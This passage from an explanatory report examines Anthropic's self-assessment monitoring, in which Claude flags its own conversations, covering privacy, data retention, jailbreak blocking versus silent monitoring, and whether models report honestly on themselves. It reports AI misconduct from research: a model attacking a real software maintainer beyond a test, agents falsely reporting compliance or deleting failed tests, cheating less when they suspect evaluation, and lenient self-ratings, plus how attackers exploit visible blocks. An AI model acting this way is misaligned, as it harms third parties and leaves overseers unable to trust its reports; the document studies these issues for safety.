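Brinsa doesn't say whether self-assessment produced either flag. The cases show that a flag can have consequences far beyond a closed account, and that people at Anthropic make the decision. They also show that a reviewer can't determine intent from a conversation alone, because a joke, a diary entry and a real plan can all contain the same words. A missed threat could lead to deaths, but a mistaken report could send armed officers to the home of someone who meant no harm.

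Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies for describing what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or how serious a message has to be. Brinsa doesn't argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent. Publishing the exact threshold could help people stay just below it. Without giving attackers much help, Anthropic could still publish how many flags its staff read, how many accounts it closes as a result, how often it contacts the police, and how often appeals succeed.

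Users can't get this information from Claude either. Brinsa cites a study in which Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno asked chatbots how a conversation reaches a human reviewer or the police. They asked between December 2025 and March 2026, before Anthropic began using self-assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 both answered that the model had no way to flag or report a conversation. That answer would now be misleading for models with self-assessment, because they do produce flags, although they don't control who reads them and can't see their earlier reports.

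### The privacy objection

After Anthropic posted about self-assessment on X, one user objected that nobody needs it and that users should decide what is moral. Another pointed out that even a 1% false-positive rate means many innocent people are flagged every day. 凤凰网 covered both comments and calls the self-assessment reports letters of denunciation.

The first objection would apply even to a perfect detector. It is reasonable for requests that affect only the user, but the victims of a scam have not agreed to let the scammer decide. The second objection depends on what happens to the false flags. In the example with 100,000 accounts, harmless accounts produce about 200,000 false flags a day. If the errors are spread evenly, a reviewer looks at about four of these accounts, and people read almost none of the conversations behind the other flags. If the errors fall mainly on security researchers,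 reviewers look at the same 2,000 innocent people every day.

Anthropic's other classifiers already checked conversations, but self-assessment can leave a written sentence about what a user wanted. If Claude writes explanations only for the conversations it flags, a user who is wrongly flagged ends up with a more revealing record than one correctly judged harmless. For example, if someone asks how to hide their location from a violent partner, Claude could flag the conversation and note that they wanted to avoid being found. The user never sees the note, so they can't correct it.

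凤凰网 also suggests that self-assessment explains why some developers have woken up to find their accounts closed. The nightly grouping makes this plausible, but the article doesn't connect any particular ban to a self-assessment report, and Anthropic's other detectors can also lead to bans.

### What Anthropic's terms allow

Anthropic already keeps conversations on its consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) for safety purposes. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's Usage Policy makes the Safeguards Team responsible for detection and monitoring. The privacy policy in force since 10 September mentions systems that flag conversations for safety review, but not human reviewers. It also allows the company to give information to law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to any person. The terms disclose the monitoring in general, but a user would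 not learn from them that the model they are talking to writes the report.

Anthropic's data retention rules for business customers changed with Fable 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, in effect since 9 June 2026, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days for trust and safety purposes, on every platform that offers these models. The change mattered most to organisations with zero data retention, including those that use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Even under a normal zero data retention agreement, Anthropic temporarily stores limited metadata and hashed versions of prompts if the customer turns on prompt caching. The hashes are codes that show whether the same prompt has been sent before.

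凤凰网 claims that a zero data retention agreement is the only way to avoid self-assessment, but from June such an agreement no longer stopped Anthropic from keeping conversations with Fable 5. The company later restored zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for eligible customers while it built an alternative. It is not clear whether self-assessment ran on these customers' conversations in the meantime.

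Anthropic defends the 30 days by arguing that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across different sessions and accounts, so analysing each conversation and discarding it at once isn't enough. It also argues that when thieves use an enterprise customer's stolen login details, their activity is hard to recognise without a record of what is normal.

A calculation supports the first argument. Suppose an account has 20 conversations a day and one of them is harmful. On most days it gets one flag, but a harmless account of the same size also gets a flag about one day in five. The difference is obvious over 30 days, when the first account gets about 29 flags and the harmless one gets 6.

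But this count requires only the flags, not the conversations. Anthropic could in principle discard the text and keep only a date, a category and a score. That would protect privacy much better, but reviewers couldn't check whether Claude was right, and a security researcher couldn't show that the 29 flagged conversations were legitimate work. A better argument for keeping the conversations is that they are needed to confirm misuse and to clear innocent people.

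### When the customer keeps the data

The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* describes enterprise customers who were put off by the 30-day rule, and notes that OpenAI had introduced a customer-storage policy a month before Anthropic offered a similar one. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal duties that limit who may see their records, and employees of an AI company are usually not among those allowed.

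Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for these customers together with Fable 5.1. The company says it developed the system with more than 100 of them. The conversations can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any flags directly to the customer, without requiring anyone at Anthropic to review them. Customers choose which of these options to turn on. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfer.

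With customer-owned storage, zero data retention means only that Anthropic keeps none of the conversations. The customer still stores them for a time, so someone could obtain them there through a break-in or a court order.

The customer's own staff are often better placed to judge a flag. A bank knows whether an employee belongs to its authorised attack team, which neither Claude nor a reviewer at Anthropic can tell from the conversation. But the customer now has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. If a bank with 50,000 harmless conversations a day received every flag from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate, it would have 500 false alarms to check. At five minutes each, that is about 42 hours of work a day. The system will be practical only if it sends far fewer flags than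 that, for instance by grouping them first.

The arrangement also depends on the customer being honest. A bank has good reason to act if a criminal with a stolen password is misusing its account, but if the organisation itself is responsible for the misuse, a flag sent to its staff warns the people under suspicion. Under these rules, the API customer with more than 100,000 child-abuse violations could have received the flags about its own traffic. Selecting customers carefully reduces this risk, and most large banks are unlikely to run romance scams. However, a dishonest employee on the team that receives the flags could still hide some of them.

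Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards mentions automated monitoring but not self-assessment, so it's not clear whether the product includes Claude's own reports. They would fit well technically, since a report with a category, a score and a one-sentence reason is convenient to send to a customer's security team. But they would probably not be enough by themselves. A thief using a stolen password may ask only ordinary questions, and the best evidence may be that the account is suddenly active at three in the morning from another country, which Claude can't see in the text of a conversation.

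## Why it runs in the background instead of blocking attacks

A nightly review reaches an account hours after the user has received Claude's answers. A real-time system would instead hold each response until Claude had written its report, and block any response Claude flagged. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment did poorly as a real-time block, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% in testing.

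### How weak the block was

The block stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked (25 of every 79). 凤凰网 doesn't say who the attackers were, how many attempts they had, which Claude model they attacked, or which other defences were running when 79% succeeded. Probably few other defences were running, since a similar share of jailbreak attempts, 86%, got past a model without classifiers in the 2025 test of Constitutional Classifiers, though that test used a different model and different attacks.

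The number of attempts affects what the result means. Suppose each attacker gets k attempts and succeeds if any of them works. If p is the chance that one attempt works without the block, and b is the share of working attempts that the block stops, then

success without the block = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

success with the block = 1 − (1 − p(1 − b))ᵏ

Setting these to 79% and 54% gives b for any number of attempts.

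| Attempts per attacker | Chance that one attempt works without the block | Share of working attempts the block stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 32% |
| 3 | 41% | 44% |
| 10 | 14% | 48% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 50% |

So even if attackers had a very large number of tries, the block stopped only about half of the attempts that would have worked, well below the 78% recall on Fable 5's ordinary traffic.

A stricter threshold could explain the whole difference. Wrongly refusing 1% of harmless conversations would annoy many customers, and Anthropic's latest blocking classifiers refuse only 0.05% of real traffic. A detector with 78% recall at a 1% false-positive rate would have about 42% recall at 0.05%, by the bell-curve estimate used earlier for the four model sizes. 凤凰网 gives no false-positive rate for the blocking test.

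A success rate also counts all successes equally. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that accounts for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools and how many different tasks it works on. If self-assessment mainly stopped jailbreaks that work on many tasks, the block would be more useful than "a third" suggests.

### What a visible block gives away

凤凰网 attributes the poor result to feedback. Blocked attackers know at once which message triggered the block, and they can keep changing their approach until something works. If Claude flags the conversation instead, they get an ordinary answer that doesn't reveal the flag.

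Repeated attempts therefore make an attacker more likely to get past a block, but also more likely to be caught by a monitor. If a detector catches 78% of attempts, with independent errors, and an attacker makes ten, a block has about an 8% chance (0.78¹⁰) of stopping all ten. A monitor has to catch only one, and has a 95% chance of doing so within two attempts. In practice the errors are not independent, because an attacker who finds an approach that works will use it again. But under silent monitoring, the attacker can't tell which approaches Claude has failed to flag.

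A company can also count blocks, so an attacker who tests a filter too often may lose the account. A ban gives the attacker some feedback even when the flags behind it were silent, but it comes later and doesn't show which of the day's conversations caused it. Since October, attackers have also been able to read that the reports exist, so keeping the flags silent now hides only the verdicts.

Because the check runs in the background, the user still receives the harmful answer. In a romance scam that takes weeks, a review the next day can still prevent most of the damage. The operators in the ShinyHunters case copied the login tokens in about 34 hours, so a nightly review might have come after much of the theft. A single answer may be enough to help someone build a biological weapon, and nobody can take it back once it has been sent.

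Anthropic therefore uses separate classifiers to block the most dangerous requests, and accepts more false alarms from them. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened the "safety margin" of its cyber classifiers, meaning the harmless and low-risk requests they block to avoid missing dangerous ones. The classifiers also block penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Offline monitoring can let such work continue while more evidence accumulates.

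The cyber classifiers also exclude some harms by design, such as fraud and scams that involve no malware, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics. A detector that considers every kind of harm is most useful in areas like these, where an immediate block is often less urgent.

### The independence objection

O'Shei objects that self-assessment relies on the model that has just produced the answer to report on itself. A small moderation model cannot reason well enough to understand context, but it is at least isolated from the jailbreak that worked on the main model. If a jailbreak has worked on Claude, using the same weights to review the exchange assumes that the attacker's framing stops working once the answer is finished. O'Shei calls this a "circular dependency". The objection applies even to a model that does not tend to conceal its own conduct.

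However, a separate classifier is only partly isolated, because any judge that reads the whole conversation also reads the manipulative text in it. The classifier does have the advantage of reading that text as a record of someone else's conversation, and the attacker has probably adapted the text to Claude's answers, not to the classifier's labels.

A classifier that reads only Claude's output avoids the manipulative text in the input, but it loses information that it may need. The food-flavouring jailbreaks exploited this, and Anthropic's classifier became more robust once it could read the input too, even though that exposed it to manipulative text.

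It is less clear whether Claude can still use the context well after a jailbreak has worked. In Anthropic's ransomware sample, Claude complied and then gave the conversation the highest priority, but one published example may not be typical. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that some models answered requests they labelled as harmful. This is weaker support than it seems, because the models were asked for the label separately and had not just written the answer. The result supports using a fresh copy of the model as the judge, which would avoid part of O'Shei's objection but lose the saving from the cache.

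O'Shei advises keeping both self-assessment, for subtle misuse spread over many turns, and fixed controls that the model's reasoning can't override, such as a rule limiting which servers an agent can reach. Anthropic's position is similar. Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as an additional layer of defence, and Anthropic also uses access controls, safety training and blocking classifiers. There is still disagreement about how much self-assessment adds when an attack has already got past the other layers.

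### Evidence that would decide it

Researchers could answer this with a set of conversations in which specialists agree that a jailbreak worked. They would give each conversation to three judges, all trained on the same rules and set to the same false-positive rate:

- Claude, continuing its own conversation
- a fresh copy of the same model, reading the conversation as a document
- an equally capable model from another company, also reading it as a document

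If Claude misses more than its fresh copy, taking part in the conversation makes its judgement worse, and O'Shei is right about the framing. If Claude and its copy do equally well but the other company's model does better, the problem is blind spots in Claude's weights, and any Claude-based classifier would share them. If all three do about equally well, the objection matters little in practice.

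The researchers should also count the conversations that both self-assessment and Anthropic's existing classifiers miss. Suppose that of 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the classifiers miss 400 and self-assessment misses 300. If the misses are independent, both miss 120, so adding self-assessment reduces the undetected cases from 400 to 120. If the classifiers also miss everything that self-assessment misses, the number falls only to 300. Self-assessment has the same recall in both cases, but it catches 280 additional jailbreaks in the first and only 100 in the second.

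More than half of the organisations that self-assessment caught had set off no other safeguard in the previous month, which is some evidence that the methods fail on different cases. But that figure leaves out any jailbreak that affected both the answer and the report.

Anthropic may be able to learn more from its existing blocking test by looking only at the attackers' first attempts. If Claude caught most of those and fewer of the later ones, feedback explains the weak result, and running silently is the right remedy. If Claude also missed many of the first attempts, and the threshold doesn't explain it, the jailbreaks were probably affecting the reports as well. Running silently would not fix that, because Claude would still fail to alert Anthropic to the attacks.

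### One setting that turned off two layers

Two detectors can fail together even if they have nothing in common as models. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. Constantin reports that the cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no record of suspicious traffic reached a reviewer.

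About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic now thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

Of the 1,197 transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged in the later scan, only 62 came from outside Anthropic's own teams and deliberate red-teaming, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse in them. Anthropic could run this scan only because it still had the raw transcripts.

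Improving the detectors helps less when a single setting can turn them all off. Suppose a blocking classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and a monitor misses 20%, independently. Together they miss 2%. Now suppose 5% of harmful requests come through a route where one setting has turned off both. The combined miss rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9%. Halving the monitor's misses would reduce this only to about 6%, while giving the monitor its own switch, so that it stays on when the classifier is off, would reduce it to about 2.9%.

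The same reasoning applies to self-assessment. Anthropic began using it in June 2026, after the gap had closed, so it could not have caught the problem. If the setting had also controlled the hidden instruction, Claude would have written no reports on this traffic, however good its judgement. O'Shei asks for independence between the judge and the model that answers, but a company also needs separate settings and records for each layer.

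It also needs an alarm for when a detector stops working. The contractors' traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic's latest classifiers, which have a 0.05% refusal rate, would block about 200 of those a day even without real misuse. A simple check for days with no blocks could have revealed the gap within the first week. Engineers can also test each route by sending a harmless message that should trigger a flag and checking that the flag arrives.

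Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to run models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company says the discovery of the first gap points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

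### Where the blocking filters stand

Anthropic has made faster progress in finding weaknesses in its filters. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or exceed all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme together. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October.

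Anthropic compared its automated system with bug bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The test paired eight questions with three generations of classifiers, for 24 pairs in total. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human submission on 23 pairs and tied on the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

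This result concerns attacking filters and doesn't show that they have become harder to break. It should help Anthropic repair them faster, but the company has not reported how well the repaired filters hold up against the same system. An outside group could also build an automated attacker, which would benefit greatly from visible blocks. If it tried 1,000 variations overnight, a blocking filter would give it 1,000 results to learn from, while silent flags would give it none.

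Anthropic does not consider its misuse classifiers good enough for its next models. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He also writes that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the company's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

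This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced in the same essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the delay applies to pretraining the next model and is mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

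Amodei didn't specify in his statement which classifiers fell short or what standard they have to meet. But self-assessment had been running for months by then, and Anthropic still held back new models. The company evidently doesn't think its existing monitoring is enough to make up for weak filters.

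## Whether a model can be trusted to report on itself

Silent monitoring only helps if Claude's reports are accurate. Claude may fail to see that it has helped with something harmful, or see the harm but judge its own answer too kindly. It may also know what happened and write something false. More training can teach Claude to recognise a new scam, and rereading a conversation as an outsider would can correct a lenient verdict, but neither does much to stop a model from lying.

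### Recognising harm it has helped with

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The model had internet access and ran without Anthropic's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. The case is relevant to self-assessment because the 78% figure comes from Fable 5, which is best understood as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

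In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation. They stopped the transcript just before the model submitted the code and replaced its earlier steps with a summary, as agent systems routinely do in long tasks. They inserted up to 16 statements into the summary, saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue from each version or asked it directly about the maintainer.

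After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is partly good news for a method that works by asking, because the model often answered correctly when asked directly about an attack it was about to carry out. When they weren't asked, the models often didn't consider the matter. Their reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

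The gap between what the models said and what they did also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap. The results of Anthropic's hidden instruction may also depend on how it is worded, although training Claude on one fixed instruction should reduce the problem.

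In a further, less encouraging experiment, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step of the continued task. As the task went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the summary still contained all 16 statements and the evidence didn't support the change. This experiment is the closest match to self-assessment, in which the model is also questioned after every response.

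If Claude's reports drift in the same way, the early ones in a long session will be more reliable than the late ones. An early flag stays on record even if later reports contradict it, but acting on any single flag in a long session would produce more false alarms. A compromise would be to look for sessions where the priority score falls while the commands become more intrusive.

In simpler cases, models recognise their own violations very well. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) studied reasoning models that should follow higher-ranking instructions, such as a developer's, when a user's instructions conflict with them. When asked, the model had near-perfect accuracy in recognising a response that broke this rule. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated to pass a test that contradicted their instructions. In 454 of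 them (97%), the agent's reasoning showed that it had recognised the conflict.

Misuse is harder to recognise than a failed instruction, because the user may have hidden the purpose. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked eight open models directly whether requests were harmful. Averaged over five datasets, the models' F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that were correct, were between 83 and 87 out of 100. The models made a fair number of mistakes even on single prompts, before they had written an answer that might bias their judgment.

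### Whether models favour their own work

Researchers have often tested whether language models prefer their own text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the effect found since 2024 as real but small, uneven, and mostly due to style. In one study it covers, 20 models judged pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down.

Some of the measured self-preference is an artefact. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better has to guess, and its guesses can look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and found that this uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Half of the experiments that had reported a bias lost statistical significance. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found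 that favouritism was stronger when the judge recognised the text as its own, especially for code. In self-assessment, Claude doesn't have to guess who wrote the answer, because it appears in Claude's own turn of the conversation.

These studies mostly compare texts by different models. For self-assessment, it matters more whether a model rates the same text more leniently when it has just written it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models. In one condition, an action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In another, it appeared in the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it.

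For code, the researchers could check the ratings by running tests. The table shows how often a model would rate a randomly chosen working patch above a failing one.

| How the model saw the patch | Its own patch | Another model's patch |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 99% | – |
| As a follow-up question | 92% | 99% |
| Written and rated in the same response | 89% | 99% |

The ratings became less accurate mainly because the models overrated their own failing patches. Other tests showed larger effects. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that a prompt injection had led them to write if it was presented as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 when asked in a new conversation, but at 0 when asked in a follow-up. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer,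 and letting the model reason longer did not reliably help.

Khullar and colleagues warn specifically against saving money by asking follow-up questions that share the main model's KV cache, which is how self-assessment works. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which began using the method about three months after the paper appeared in March 2026. Their comparison is close to the one that would test O'Shei's objection, but it uses the model's own work in place of a jailbreak.

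### How much leniency could affect self-assessment

Two differences give good reason to expect a smaller effect in self-assessment. The monitors in these experiments were only prompted, while Claude loses points in training when its report is more lenient than the teacher's. The models in the experiments also rated their own actions, whereas Claude mostly assesses the user's request.

That difference disappears when Claude has complied. Calling a request harmful after fulfilling it implies that the answer was a mistake, whereas calling it harmful after refusing it does not. So any leniency is likely to be strongest in the conversations where Claude helped, which are also the most dangerous ones.

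An overall recall of 78% could be consistent with a large difference of this kind. Suppose Claude refused in 700 of 1,000 harmful conversations and complied in 300. If it flags 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, it flags 630 + 150 = 780, or 78%. Anthropic could check this easily because every full report records whether Claude refused, and the reference classifier can label the rest. Neither the summary by Zhang and colleagues nor the article in 凤凰网 gives separate recall figures for the two groups.

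An even shift in the scores would do little damage. If Claude subtracted two points from every priority score, Anthropic could lower its high-priority threshold from 7 to 5 and find the same conversations. Uneven leniency is worse because it changes the order of the conversations. If Claude gives a 5 to a ransomware request that it refused, and a 4 to one that it fulfilled and should have scored 8, reviewers who start at the top of the list will read the failed attempt before the successful one.

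Khullar and colleagues found that the bias often vanished when a model rated another model's work, so testing a monitor on ready-made examples can make it look better than it is. The 78% in Anthropic's test comes from real Fable 5 traffic, where Claude wrote the answers, so it should already reflect any leniency that the reference classifier doesn't share. But if another model wrote many of the answers in the training examples, Claude got less training in judging its own.

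Anthropic could also measure the leniency directly by having a fresh copy of Claude read a sample of conversations as documents. For the 20,000-token conversation in the earlier example, this would take about ten times as much computation as the latest turn, because the copy can't use the cache. Rereading one turn in 1,000 would add about 1% to the total computation. If the fresh copy gave systematically higher priority scores than the original Claude to conversations in which Claude had complied, Anthropic would know how much to correct the original scores.

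### Anthropic's own checks for favouritism

Anthropic often uses Claude models to judge other Claude models, so it has tested them for bias. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment in which models scored how safely an agent had behaved. Some of the transcripts included unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user or giving itself more permissions. The prompt attributed each transcript to either Claude or another company's model, but a small Claude model had produced them all.

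Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably better scores to transcripts it believed were Claude's. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10. For a version of Mythos Preview, it was under 0.1 and not statistically significant.

This result is reassuring about judges that read labelled transcripts, but it provides little evidence about self-assessment. Khullar and colleagues found that explicit labels changed ratings only slightly, typically by half a point or less. The large shifts came when an action appeared in the model's own turn and the model had actually generated it. Anthropic avoided that situation by using transcripts from a different model, so that the judge could not recognise its own work.

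Anthropic also ran a behavioural audit of Mythos Preview, in which one model tests another in many invented situations and a judge scores the results. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both served as judges. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, says that the two judges' scores showed consistent trends and that Anthropic found no evidence of self-favouring. This is better evidence than the labelled transcripts, since Mythos Preview was judging its own behaviour. But an audit judge reads a finished transcript, and consistency between the two judges can't rule out a bias that both Claude models share.

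### What agents admit to users

A model can recognise what it has done, judge it correctly, and still leave it out of its report. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because they usually finish a task with a summary for the user.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested agents that kept working on a task until some of them broke a rule, then classified their final reports. These are the results for five of the models:

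| Model | Violations examined | Falsely reported compliance | Described the action, not the violation | Disclosed the violation | Left it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Two other models, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never falsely reported compliance, but the study examined only 10 violations by Qwen and 5 by DeepSeek. The models that broke the rules more often also tended to disclose it less often. This is a problem for any system that relies on self-reports, because the reports are least reliable from the models that break the rules most.

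Many agents described what they had done without calling it a violation, so a careful reader could still notice the problem. But a self-assessment that marks a conversation as harmless probably contains no such description.

*Truthgate* (2026) had a much better result. It gave coding agents impossible tasks, and some cheated by writing a special case to fit a failing test. In all 55 unscripted cases of cheating, the agent admitted this in its final report. A language model that read only the final reports identified every cheat and wrongly accused 5 of 202 honest agents. With a sample of 55, the true disclosure rate could still be as low as about 95%, but that is far from the behaviour of Gemma 4 26B.

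The models and the situations both differ. A special case in a short program is easy to describe and easy for the user to find. A model may be more reluctant to admit breaking an explicit rule, and the user may find the violation harder to discover. Figures from actual use fall between the extremes. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In one, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests.

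These reports all differ somewhat from a self-assessment in their audience and training. An agent writes its summary for a user who wants to hear that the task is done, and training may have rewarded it for pleasing that user. Claude writes a self-assessment for Anthropic, and its training rewards agreement with the teacher. The coding results show that a model won't necessarily report truthfully on its own work, but they don't measure how often Claude's hidden reports are false.

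### Training a model to confess

Zhang and colleagues build partly on OpenAI's work on confessions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer and rewarded honesty in the confession regardless of how well the model did the task. The trained models missed few cases of misbehaviour.

An example shows why the rewards have to be independent. Suppose a model gets 10 points by cheating. If it loses those points by confessing, it ends up with 0. If it denies cheating, and a judge detects the lie half the time and takes the points away, it keeps 5 on average, so it learns to deny. If confessing doesn't affect the points for the task, the model keeps all 10 by confessing and still averages 5 by denying. It may go on cheating, but it no longer gains by hiding it.

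The honesty may also carry over to things the training never covered. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned models on 770 examples in which they admitted their own factual mistakes. The researchers then gave the models a secret harmful objective, let them work as agents, and questioned them afterwards. The trained models revealed the objective almost every time, even when they had been told to conceal it and given a false one to offer instead. Separate monitors and models without this training detected almost nothing.

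The effect is remarkable for so few examples, but the secret objective came from the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. The models had to choose between an instruction to conceal and a trained habit of admitting mistakes. A model that had acquired its own aim during training might have stronger reasons to protect it, and researchers can't test this by putting such an aim into a prompt.

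*Split Personality Training* puts the weights that produce the honest report in a small add-on, which is switched off while the main model answers, so training the report cannot change the answers. Anthropic trains Claude's own weights to write the reports, so it has to rely on masking and the design of the rewards to keep that training from affecting the answers.

All these methods need someone who knows what a truthful report would contain. The researchers knew the secret objective because they had written it. In self-assessment, the teacher has only the conversation as evidence, so it can't reward Claude for revealing a motive that left no trace there.

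### Tests a model may recognise

Honesty tests are also less convincing if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The author calls the results very tentative.

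The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For self-assessment, the best remedy is to check Claude's reports from ordinary traffic, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

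### When the user is the suspect

凤凰网 lists deception among the method's limits. A future model that had learned to deceive in its answers could also lie in its reports.

Trusting Claude's own report is a smaller problem than it sounds for misuse, because the suspect is the user, and Claude has no obvious reason to protect a stranger who runs a scam. The main evidence is the user's messages, which Claude can't edit. Anthropic can show the same messages to a different model or a human reviewer, and can train Claude on labels based on them. A deceptive model could in principle shield a user who shared its aims, but it would have to recognise that user and leave no sign in the conversation.

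Misconduct by the model is different because Claude writes both the evidence and the report. An agent that deliberately adds a security flaw to a program can describe the change as an ordinary improvement, and an outside reader may take the flaw for a mistake. Self-assessment has flagged some of Claude's unauthorised actions, but these flags don't show what share of such actions Claude reports, because any it concealed would be missing.

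A model can also give a false report without intending to deceive. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think that training may have favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task. Such a model could wrongly report, without planning to lie, that it had attacked a simulation.

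Replacing self-assessment with a separate monitor wouldn't necessarily solve this. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account, such as a log of the commands the model ran and the servers it reached.

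Random checks are less likely to catch rare lies than common mistakes. Suppose Claude conceals its own misconduct in one conversation in 10,000. If reviewers read 1,000 random conversations that Claude called harmless, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one such case, and they might not recognise it if they do.
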